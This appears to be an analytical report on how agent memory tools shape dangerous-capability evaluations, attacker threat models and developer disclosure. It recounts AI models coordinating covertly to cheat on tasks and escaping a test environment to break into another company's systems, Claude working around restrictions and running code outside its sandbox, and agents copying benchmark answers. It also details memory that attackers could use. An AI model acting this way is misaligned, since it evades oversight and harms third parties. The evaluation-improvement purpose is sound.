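Memory may still matter for biological risk, despite the HealthBench results. The biology tests that AISI describes cover open-ended questions, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, which an agent can often handle within one context window. A person attempting a real project might return to the model over several weeks with new laboratory results, and the model would need a record of what had already failed. The delay between steps could make stored notes more useful in that situation, even if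 longer reasoning is not. None of these budget experiments tests it.

AISI compared the time people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve it, using 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. According to The Decoder, agents need roughly millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and billions for one that takes a week. An agent that adds 4,000 tokens per turn and rereads its context each time would fill a million-token window after processing about 125 million tokens, so it would need some form of memory long before it finished a week-long task. But AISI has tested this relationship only in hacking and software engineering, and it reports wide variation around the trend. It is unknown whether the relationship holds for autonomy tasks, such as earning money or keeping itself running for weeks.

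## What memory could attackers and developers' own agents realistically have?

A misuse test should include the memory that a real attacker could obtain, which depends on who the attacker is and how much work the memory takes. Some memory takes almost no work to obtain because developers include it in their ordinary products.

### Memory that comes with the product

Compaction is the easiest form of memory to get. When a customer requests it, OpenAI's service keeps all the user's messages word for word and replaces the rest of the record with an encrypted item, according to company documentation quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. An attacker's own instructions should therefore survive repeated compaction without any effort from the attacker.

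A notes file takes slightly more work. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude can create, read, edit and delete, available on every model since Claude 4. The customer adds one line to each request and runs a small program to carry out the file operations. Anthropic supplies ready-made programs for Python and TypeScript. Its service also provides a note-taking strategy by automatically instructing the model to check the directory before doing anything else, record its progress, and assume that its context might be reset at any moment.

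In advice that any attacker can read, Anthropic suggests using this tool together with compaction for long-running agents. For software projects that span several sessions, it also suggests that the first session create a progress log and a checklist, which later sessions read when they start and update before they end.

The files stay on the customer's own systems. If Anthropic bans an attacker's account, the attacker still has the notes and can load them into another account or give them to another company's model. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a hosted alternative in which several agents can share a store and a log records which agent and session wrote each entry. Customers can export files from the hosted store too, but an attacker has good reason to avoid the log.

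OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra. Besides keeping notes in Codex, Astra can search its earlier context windows, so it can find an old test result that its notes left out. Users had to turn this feature on at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it Astra's default within weeks. An evaluator who tests Astra with compaction alone may therefore give it less memory than Codex subscribers get by default.

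Attackers can also replace a product's memory with free software. Nguyen and colleagues published their rule-based compaction program as a proxy, which sits between the agent program and the model's service and shortens the text that passes through. It works with Claude Code and Codex, needs no training or extra model calls, and did at least as well as ordinary summaries in their tests. They also ran GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model, inside Claude Code, which shows that a commercial harness can run models from other developers.

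### Memory that takes work

A searchable store takes little work to set up, but filling it with specialist knowledge takes a lot, because somebody has to collect the techniques, check that they work and keep them up to date. An attacker can hire an expert to do this, or have agents do it over many months.

To build up memory over many operations, an attacker has to carry out those operations. Each one adds to the notes but risks detection, and old entries become less useful as targets change. An evaluator can approximate this kind of memory by letting an agent practise on development tasks and keep its notes.

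The third costly option is to train a model to manage its own memory. *CompactionRL* does this by rewarding both the model's summaries and its actions based on whether the task succeeded. This training requires control of the weights and enough hardware to run the model many times. The gains did not consistently carry over when the model worked in a single context window without compaction, so an attacker who used this method might have to keep using a matching memory system. Customers of frontier developers can avoid this expense because models such as OpenAI's are already trained to work with summaries.

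### Four kinds of attacker

Besides the differences in skill and resources that the AI Security Institute models, attackers differ in how they reach the model, which affects what memory they can use:

| Memory | Customer of a guarded service | User of open weights | Thief of weights | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Free | Free | Free, but without the developer's servers | Free |
| Notes file and search | Free | Free | Free | Free |
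| Preserved reasoning state | Free, but only inside the service | Free | Free for new runs, unavailable for old ones | Free |
| Specialist library | Costly | Costly | Costly | Costly, unless the developer has one |
| Memory from many operations | Costly | Costly | Costly | Costly, unless internal agents' notes are useful |
| Training in memory use | Mostly unavailable | Costly | Costly | Costly |

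"Free" here means the memory adds little to the cost of running the model. The entries for thieves and insiders are inferences from how the products work, because the documented cases involve customers or people using stolen customer access.

A guarded service is one where the developer keeps the weights, filters requests and can ban users. Attackers who use one get the best models and the newest memory features, so their main difficulty is avoiding the safeguards. They can send the model's encrypted reasoning back to the service, but they can't read it or use it with another model, so an attacker who is banned loses that reasoning but keeps the agent's notes.

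Someone who runs an open-weight model can save all of its reasoning as plain text, and no provider can switch off the memory or read the logs. But open-weight models are weaker than frontier closed models, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the gap in mid-2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a long simulated network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

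AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on the long attack because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan, so the larger gap there doesn't show that open models are worse at using memory. AISI also tested fewer networks than short tasks. It did no special elicitation for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would match the larger jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the comparison predates GPT-6 Astra.

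If the gap stays near this size, a test of a closed model with memory is also a rough forecast of what someone could do with an open-weight model about half a year later. They could run it without the safeguards and combine it with any memory in the table.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position as an open-weight user, but with a better model. The thief could read new reasoning in plain text, because the developer's service, not the model, encrypts it. Encrypted reasoning saved from earlier conversations would remain unreadable without the developer's keys. The thief would also have to replace the developer's compaction. An ordinary summary might do, but a model trained with one kind of compaction could perform worse with another. Outsiders can't read the compaction item that OpenAI returns, so they can't easily judge how much performance a thief would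 lose by replacing it.

An insider who works through the developer's internal systems could have all of this at once, possibly along with an unreleased model and notes that internal agents have already written. Monitoring is the main obstacle. An insider who copies the weights and leaves is in the same position as a thief, and loses access to whatever stays on the developer's servers.

### How attackers have kept records between sessions

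Anthropic has published several accounts of attackers who misused Claude and stored material between sessions. The earliest, in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The criminal gave Claude "persistent context for every interaction" through an instruction file containing a cover story, preferred methods and a scheme for prioritising targets. The attacker supplied this memory, but Claude still made many tactical and strategic decisions itself.

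Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes more elaborate record-keeping. A group that Anthropic identified as Chinese and state-sponsored targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A coordinating program tracked the state of each attack and combined results from different sessions, while Claude recorded what it had found and done in structured text files. These records allowed operations lasting several days to resume without a person reconstructing the progress, and one operator could hand over to another. MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods also lists servers that kept the campaign's state between sessions.

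The coordinating program kept track of the whole operation and gave each instance of Claude a small task that looked legitimate by itself. Evaluators who test only a single agent that keeps all its own notes in a file could miss what a model can contribute to such a system.

The records were also unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. A false claim saved in a file could mislead later sessions.

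By 2026, less experienced people were using similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords, progress and standing instructions between sessions. Its agents also consulted a knowledge base the group had built while researching software flaws. So a small team could build at least two of the resource-intensive kinds of memory, a specialist library and notes from many operations.

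Attackers have also used stored material outside hacking. In some influence operations, which are covert efforts to manipulate public opinion, operators reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Others kept lists of banned words and approved sources. Evaluators testing whether a model can help run a propaganda campaign should therefore consider giving it supplied memory, even if each article is short enough to write in one context window.

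Attackers don't have to build the whole system themselves. Anthropic reports that free hacking frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding from the 2025 espionage campaign. The cost of tokens isn't always a limit either, since one hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys. Access to the strongest models was harder to get. One group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

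Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Memory is part of orchestration, but Anthropic's reports don't compare operations with and without stored records, so they can't show how much memory helped. They also cover only Claude, and Anthropic chose the 2026 cases because they were notable, not typical. The reports are therefore good evidence that attackers use such memory, but weak evidence of how many do.

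### How far a small budget goes

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, propose limiting a hypothetical attacker by budget. Their Princeton-led team allowed eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, which cost less than $36. The attacker could spend this time in five ways:

- making more attempts at the task
- allowing more turns in each attempt
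- having the model revise the prompt after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign the agent program.

They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, on 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The basic agent solved 58 per cent in a single attempt. The best use of the budget raised that rate by more than 40 per cent, which would bring it to over 81 per cent. Some of that gain comes from having several attempts instead of one. But revising the prompt also beat repeating the task the same number of times, so what the model learned from its failures helped.

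Memory isn't one of the five options. Wei and colleagues define an agent as a model, a memory and a scaffold:

θ = {*M*, *mem*, *S*}

The memory (*mem*) starts each attempt empty and records every action and its result. The attacker can improve the model (*M*) by training it and the scaffold (*S*) by redesigning it, but has no separate way to improve the memory.

Prompt revision works as memory across runs. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record of that attempt and the earlier revisions, then adds advice to the instructions for the next one. Wei and colleagues found that, of the five methods, this one had the greatest potential to increase risk. Memory within a run also mattered, because the context window could become the limit when they allowed more turns, especially if the scaffold couldn't shorten the record. Some agents also kept repeating the same command, and extra turns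 didn't fix this.

Learning from failure in this way requires a target that resets. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. They assume that an attacker gets only one attempt at such a target and has to improve the agent beforehand on similar tasks. So notes from earlier attempts on the same target are realistic if the attacker can restore it to its original state, as with a program copied to the attacker's own computer. For a live company network, notes from practice on other networks are more realistic.

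Wei and colleagues also rule out outside help, such as expert knowledge or a stronger model, because it would make it unclear whether the tested model or the outside source created the risk. This restriction makes sense for measuring what the model adds, but it would be too strict for estimating what the group with the knowledge base could do. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers often have options beyond those tested in the paper.

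The number of runs an attacker can afford depends heavily on the model. At the prices AISI used in mid-2026, a run of 100 million tokens through a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro; the last two are open-weight models. A budget of $36 would pay for 30 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not for one full run with GLM-5.2. Compaction and a notes file fit within any of these budgets, so a misuse test should include them even when it represents a poor attacker.

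### When there is no attacker

Some evaluations assess what an AI agent might do by itself, for example while working inside the company that developed it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), includes this case by defining dangerous capabilities in terms of what a model can enable an actor, "or, in some cases, itself", to accomplish.

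For a developer's own agents, the fair comparison is the memory they already have at work, rather than what an attacker's budget would allow. An agent can use whatever its developer provides and whatever it finds or writes while working, without having to buy any of it. It may read the company's code and internal documents every day, and these could be especially useful if it acted against the company.

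That memory should also be easier to determine than an attacker's, since the developer can inspect its own systems. If its agents use searchable context windows, the test agent should have them too. If several agents share a store, the test should include entries that other agents wrote. Those entries would count as supplied memory, but they would be realistic for an agent that normally works with such entries.

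A list of official memory features may still omit channels that agents create themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a hacking evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Weeks before the break-ins, according to a timeline CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel, which they later used during the break-ins.

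A channel like this can also serve as memory if its messages remain after the run ends. The evaluator therefore has to consider the tools the developer labels as memory and every other place where an agent can leave text for itself or another agent, including shared drives and code repositories.

A realistic test sometimes gives agents less memory. If a developer erases its agents' notes after every session, and the agents have nowhere else to write, a test that starts with an empty notes file represents them fairly. The result holds only while that policy lasts, so a developer that turns on persistent notes, as OpenAI planned to do by default for Astra in Codex, would need to rerun the test.

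An agent that copied its own weights to an outside computer would, like someone who stole the weights, lack the developer's compaction servers and the encrypted reasoning from its earlier work. It could still use free memory software and any notes it took with it. A test of whether it could keep operating there should provide that software and those notes, but not the developer's internal memory services.

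## What do the evaluators' rules say about memory tools?

In its rules for dangerous capability tests, only METR explicitly asks for a way to keep long runs going, even though an attacker can add compaction and a notes file with almost no effort and many deployed agents already have both. The UK AI Security Institute, the large developers and the European Union ask more generally for strong or realistic elicitation, so testers have to decide whether that includes memory. Anthropic publishes long accounts of its tests but often gives the time or token limit without explaining what the agent could remember.

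### METR's minimum equipment

METR wrote its 2024 elicitation guidelines mainly for autonomous abilities. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the output, and it must have "a way to manage long tasks given context-length limits". Trimming the context, summarizing it or keeping notes would each satisfy this rule, since any method is allowed. METR supplied some baseline agents but said it expected developers to have much better ones, including ones that manage context length better.

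Under another, stricter METR rule, a tester who has several versions of a scaffold must use the one that performs best. The tester can either run them all or run some and justify the choice. An agent with a notes file counts as another version, so a tester who has built one can leave it out if it lowers the score, but not just because the plain scaffold is simpler.

In a companion protocol for autonomy tests, METR sets the token budget in money. The agent should be able to spend at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task, and the tester should calculate that spending as if the provider reused its earlier processing of repeated text. If a task takes an expert one hour and the expert charges $100, the agent's budget is at least $200. At the price in AISI's 50-million-token experiment, about 20 cents per million tokens, $200 buys a billion tokens. An agent that adds 4,000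 tokens per turn and stops when its 200,000-token window is full has spent about $1, or 0.5% of its budget, counting the earlier text that is processed again on each turn. To spend the rest, it would have to compact its context about 200 times.

METR hasn't kept to this rule in its own later work. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 85 cents per million tokens, well above the 20-cent average in the earlier experiment. At that price, the 8 million tokens METR gave the model in February 2026 would cost about $7, which is what that expert charges for about four minutes, while many of METR's tasks take people hours. But quadrupling the budget barely changed the result in Claude Code, so the shortfall probably did little harm on those tasks. The rule would matter more for the longest tasks in the 2024 protocol, which take a person up to 256 hours. One such task is to find a weakness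 in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet.

METR also says testers can judge whether they have done enough by asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score. When they finish, they should declare that they know of no easy way to improve it dramatically. Testers could hardly declare this if they left compaction off and their runs ended because the context window was full. An outside reviewer could also catch the omission, because METR wants a written explanation for every failed run. METR classes a wrong token or time limit that stops a run early as a bug, so the tester has to fix it.

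Under METR's standard, a test is deficient if its tasks are long enough to fill the agent's context window and the agent has no way to handle a full one. A test with compaction but no notes file meets the minimum, unless the tester has reason to think notes would raise the score. METR offers the standard as a voluntary example for others to adopt.

### The AI Security Institute's checklist

The AI Security Institute wrote a checklist of good practice for its own elicitation experiments so that results from different teams would be comparable. Its published summary describes several ways to get more out of a model. Testers can write prompts that encourage planning, give the model a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet, choose the best of several answers, build a scaffold, or have several copies of the model criticise each other. The summary doesn't mention memory, compaction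 or notes. The institute points to research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have.

Some of the general advice would still lead a careful tester to consider memory. The institute tells its teams to find and fix "egregious failures", and a run that ends only because the context window is full looks like one. It also asks for a pilot study, which would show how often that happens. Researchers share negative results internally, so if one team finds that a notes file doesn't help, other teams at the institute don't have to repeat the work, but outsiders don't see those results.

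The institute went beyond its summary in the 50-million-token experiment by giving its agents compaction. But its published advice doesn't list memory among the techniques, so a tester could follow the advice without ever thinking about memory.

### The developers' safety frameworks

Each large developer has a framework that describes how it tests for severe risks. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to test models with the best available scaffolds, to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could get out of them. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind tries to give the model suitable scaffolding and other additions, so the test covers the systems people are likely to build with the model.

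Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's standard mentions memory, but both give evaluators reason to include it. Codex now gives GPT-6 Astra a notes file and a way to search its earlier context windows. If those features help on long hacking tasks, a scaffold without them isn't the best available, so evaluators should include them under OpenAI's standard. Google DeepMind's standard supports including compaction more directly, because developers of long-running agents commonly use it.

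Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under that version, describes one of the main duties. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Giving an existing model a much better memory tool wouldn't trigger this duty, because it applies to new models. The next regular Risk Report could cover the change, but until then the published assessment would describe a weaker agent than the one customers have.

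### What Anthropic disclosed for each test

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a developer discloses in practice. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran most of its dangerous capability tests on Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version. The system card doesn't give the context window size for any of the tests below.

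| Test | Limit on each attempt | Memory | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA design (biology) | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens | Not stated | Not stated |
| RNA design with earlier reports (biology) | 24 hours of tool use, 2 million tokens | Eight reports by an older model | Not stated |
| Virus-shell prediction (biology) | 24 hours, 2 million tokens | Not stated | None |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 300 turns | Not stated | Not stated |
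| ExploitGym (hacking) | 2 or 6 hours | Not stated | Not stated |
| OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147 (hacking) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CoBench (autonomy) | A token budget of unstated size | A snapshot of company records | Not stated |

**Biology.** In the RNA test, the model receives scored RNA sequences and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. In the virus-shell test, it predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA test, and eight at the virus-shell test under each of five conditions.

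The missing information about compaction may not matter much. If the million-token budget in the basic RNA test counts text again each time the agent rereads it, an agent that adds 4,000 tokens per turn runs out after 21 turns, with only 84,000 tokens in its context. If the budget counts each token once, the agent runs out just as it fills a million-token window. Either way, an agent with the model's full window would never need compaction. With a 2-million-token budget, it would need compaction only if each token counts once. The budget restricts the agent more than its memory does, so adding a notes file without raising the budget would probably achieve little.

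One of these tests, the second version of the RNA test, includes memory. Anthropic gave the model eight reports that Claude Mythos Preview had written about its earlier attempts, with their scores, and asked it to improve on them. These reports are supplied memory because an older model wrote them. Every model received the same eight, which keeps the comparison between models fair. Mythos 5.1 did better with the reports on all the measures Anthropic used, but Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 did not improve on one of them, prediction accuracy over all sequences.

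The improvement can't be attributed to the reports alone, because this version also allowed twelve times as much tool use and twice as many tokens. Anthropic regards the result as an early sign of how well a model learns from previous attempts, a skill that matters for designing something over many rounds. But the result can't count towards Anthropic's warning levels for the RNA test, because those levels are based on the scores of 57 human participants who didn't see earlier reports.

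Anthropic's conclusion about biological risk relies heavily on people working with the model. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Its reasons include the model's lack of original ideas, its poor strategic judgment, and plans that ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff. Anthropic says better harnesses and prompts reduced these failures somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort".

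A notes file is unlikely to supply original ideas, so that part of the conclusion seems fairly safe. The reason the model ignored limits is less clear. It may have disregarded a constraint that was still in its context, or compaction may have dropped the constraint, as happened with the rules against cheating in Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs. Readers can't tell which occurred without knowing how the testers managed long conversations. The testers had web search and research tools, and Anthropic doesn't mention a memory tool.

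Tools also caused problems in the next round of tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise with Mythos 5.2 in which teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes partly to particular products and tool use rather than to the model. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should fix such faults before drawing conclusions about the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below the higher biological threshold, but doubts that this method would give warning before somebody works out how to overcome the models' usual failures.

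Anthropic ran its hacking tests through the interface customers use, with the safeguards off. That interface offers compaction and a memory directory, but the card doesn't record whether the testers used either.

That omission matters most for ExploitBench. The model receives a flawed version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' programs, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It is allowed 300 turns. If it added 4,000 tokens per turn, it would fill a 200,000-token window at turn 50 and a million-token window at turn 250. The card doesn't describe the memory policy that determines what happens after that.

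Anthropic used the harness that the benchmark's creators provide for every model, instead of one built for Claude. That is a good choice for comparing models, but for judging risk, METR's rule would require evidence that a harness built for Claude does no better. A simple change of procedure raised the score, which suggests unused ability. In half of the runs, the harness told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early without full success, and the average number of steps completed rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16.

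The missing details hardly matter in the Firefox test. Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, so better memory could raise its success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

Each of these tests covers only an attack on a single piece of software. Anthropic's higher tier of hacking risk is for models that can carry out whole operations on their own, develop new methods and adapt to stay inside a system. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier but reports that the model is getting closer to the higher one. AISI's simulated networks show that an agent has most to remember during a whole operation, but the card's own hacking tests give little evidence about such operations either way.

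The time limits are also short compared with the work Anthropic advertises. ExploitGym allows two or six hours. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer model writing a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A customer or attacker who runs an agent that long will usually need some way of managing its context.

**Autonomy.** To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, Anthropic no longer uses its older automated research tasks, because recent models beat the best human scores on many of them. It relies mainly on its staff's experience with the model, along with an index of benchmark results and internal measures of the pace of research. The staff presumably used whatever memory their everyday tools provide, so their experience is realistic evidence about the agents Anthropic runs. But they may never have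 tried the set-up that would get the most from the model, and the card doesn't list the memory features they had.

CoBench is the autonomy test most relevant to memory tools. The model receives the code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past moment in Anthropic's history, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. These records serve as a large store of supplied memory, which is appropriate because an agent working inside the company could read such records. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5. Anthropic suggests this may be because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations on the same token budget, but doubts that this had a large effect.

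METR tested the same model, Mythos 5.1, for Anthropic over ten working days, using three tasks, benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. It concluded that the model probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. An agent on such a project would certainly exceed its context window, but METR's stated reason is that the model's research judgment is below expert level, which memory alone wouldn't fix. METR's published summary doesn't describe how the agents in its three tasks handled long contexts.

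### Fuller disclosure for ordinary benchmarks

Anthropic gives more detail about memory for benchmarks that don't test dangerous capabilities. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it reports that it capped total tokens "across contexts" at 1 million and did not use compaction. It says the context window never exceeds 1 million tokens on any of the ordinary benchmarks. It also describes its multi-agent tests in enough detail for someone else to rebuild them, including which agents see the original task and how agents message each other and share code.

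Anthropic welcomes version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a programming benchmark, partly because differences between harnesses, including their "compaction strategy", now distort the scores less. Compaction could distort hacking scores too, so Anthropic has the same reason to report it for those.

Habit is a likelier explanation for these omissions than security. Readers of ordinary benchmarks compare companies' scores and ask about settings, while no outsider can run Anthropic's private biology tests. Security could explain some of the omissions, because a full account of a weapons test might help an attacker, but stating that an agent used compaction at a certain length or started with an empty notes file reveals nothing about weapons.

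Even when a developer publishes its settings, they can be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, gave "a 1M token limit" in one section. Six days later Anthropic corrected this to an unlimited token budget. Those are very different tests of a long-running agent, and readers could not have known about the error without the correction.

### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

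Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Anthropic had found earlier, while preparing the September card, that a model with an unrestricted tool for opening web pages could use public websites to run its own code outside the test environment. It therefore limited the tool for Humanity's Last Exam to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

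Under the suspension, an agent can still compact its context, keep notes and search its own records, but it can't look up a manual or the details of a newly published software flaw on the web. Real attackers can, so a hacking test without web access may understate what they could do. Losing web access matters less when the model already knows the material or the task doesn't need it. For instance, Anthropic had already run the virus-shell test without internet access.

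Testers can recover part of what they lost by saving relevant pages and letting the agent search the copy. Unlike with the live web, every run then uses the same material, but someone has to decide which pages to save. A broad copy of public websites approximates an ordinary attacker's internet, while a small set of pages chosen for their relevance to the target is closer to the expert library that only some attackers would have.

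Cutting off web access also removes a hidden form of memory. An agent that can post to a public site can leave text there and find it in a later run, even after the tester has wiped its notes. Without live access, testers can be more confident that an agent described as starting with no memory of earlier runs really did. Developers also appear to be adapting their ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score on the "offline set" of OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use.

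### The European code and the American draft

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, comes closest to an enforceable rule. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic says it meets such obligations through its Frontier Compliance Framework. The code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art and keeps the risk of under-elicitation low. Its list of techniques includes adjusting the computing power available during the test, the scaffolding and the tools, but doesn't mention memory.

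Two further requirements give more guidance on memory tools than the list does. Signatories must match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and they must test the model under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, including equivalent scaffolding and tool access. Compaction falls under both requirements, so a signatory that ran a long hacking test in which the agent stopped at the end of its context window would probably fail to meet either. The same reasoning applies to a notes file if the product includes one, but to a specialist library only if the company's risk scenario involves attackers who have one. This is an interpretation of general wording, and a company could answer that its tasks never fill the window.

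Signatories send reports on their models to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may still learn about a setting that is missing from a public system card.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it and tests without memory doesn't break any American rule. The developer would still have to defend the test by showing that its claim doesn't extend to agents with better memory.

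The table compares these positions, taking a "long test" to be one in which runs fill the context window.

| Body | What it asks for | Is a long test without memory deficient? |
|---|---|---|
| METR | A way to manage long tasks; the best-performing scaffold | Yes |
| AI Security Institute | Good scaffolds and tools; repair of egregious failures | Probably, though its summary doesn't name memory |
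| OpenAI | The best available scaffolds | Yes, if memory raises the score |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolding like that of systems people will build | Probably |
| Anthropic | Regular testing against risk thresholds, with published findings | No stated rule on memory |
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art elicitation that matches misusers and expected use | Probably, for signatories |
| NIST draft AI 800-2 | Voluntary good practice for automated benchmarks | Not in any binding sense |

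## How can memory make a test result misleading?

An evaluator who follows METR's rule and gives the agent a way to manage long runs can still get a misleading score. Memory can make the score too high by carrying an answer into the test, or too low by dropping a fact the agent needs. It can also change how willing a model is to attempt a harmful task, which looks like a change in ability if the evaluator counts refusals as failures.

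### Attempts that share notes

Evaluators usually let a model try each task several times. In its 2025 study of hacking transcripts, AISI counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and by that measure the newest models solved 55 per cent of the tasks. The benefit of extra attempts depends partly on whether the agent remembers the earlier ones.

Suppose an agent that starts fresh has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent. Now suppose the agent carries its notes from one attempt to the next (cross-run memory), and that this adds 5 percentage points each time. Its chance of success rises from 10 per cent on the first attempt to 55 per cent on the tenth, and the chance that all ten fail is:

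0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × … × 0.45 ≈ 0.016

At least one attempt now succeeds about 98 per cent of the time, and the average attempt succeeds 32.5 per cent of the time.

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 10% (first attempt) | How likely is the agent to succeed if it gets one try at an unfamiliar target? |
| 65% (any of ten fresh attempts) | How likely is an attacker to succeed who can retry but keeps no notes? |
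| 98% (any of ten linked attempts) | How likely is an attacker to succeed who can retry and keeps notes? |
| 32.5% (average linked attempt) | What share of the attempts in a series of exactly ten will succeed? |

The average is the easiest figure to misread. It is more than three times the first-attempt rate, and it depends on how many attempts the evaluator ran, since the average over the first five is only 20 per cent.

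Standard formulas for repeated attempts give wrong results for the same reason. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen attempts succeeds, which makes sense only if the order of the attempts doesn't matter. Choosing three of these ten linked attempts at random would give a pass@3 of about 70 per cent. But an attacker who stopped after three attempts would succeed only 39 per cent of the time, because the agent would never reach the later attempts, when its notes are better.

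Ten linked attempts also count as only one trial of the series. To estimate the 98 per cent figure, the evaluator has to run the whole series several times, starting each run with an empty notes file.

If the evaluator wants independent attempts, the agent must begin each one with no trace of the others. *ThunderSync* (2026), a study of faster agent training, gives a suitable protocol in which every attempt resets both the environment and the agent's history, and no solution or feedback carries over to later attempts.

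Researchers can wrongly believe that a test meets this standard. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) report finding this problem in their own system, in which several agents answer questions together and save their reasoning in a searchable store. The store kept its contents between test runs. When they checked one run, the store already held reasoning about all 100 of its questions. On one dataset, scores had risen with each repeat in all six groups of runs they compared. Correcting the error lowered one score from 0.2949 to 0.2282. They suggest searching the store with the test questions before the run and treating any close match as contamination.

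### Answers in the store

Answers can get into memory from evaluators as well as from the agent's own earlier solutions. For example, if the only way into a test network is through a backup server, an evaluator who has seen the task may write a reminder in the notes template to check backup servers. Unlike general advice on searching a network, the reminder helps only with that target.

Searchable libraries are harder to check because they are large. NIST checked whether agents had found answers online to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. It found three cases with GPT-5, one with o3, and none with the nine other models. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a published write-up of the challenge and submitted the flag from it. A library built from saved web pages could contain the same write-up, so cutting off internet access doesn't remove the problem.

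The effect can be larger on other tests. *Search-time Contamination*, a study from Scale AI, found that models with web search scored significantly higher on Humanity's Last Exam when they retrieved a public copy of the exam with its answers. One system reached a wrong answer, compared it with the copy's, and submitted the copy's instead. NIST cites a drop of about 15 per cent in performance when models lost access to a site that hosted many such benchmarks. It also reports that agents fixing software bugs found later versions of the code in the project's history, which an evaluator might not think of as memory.

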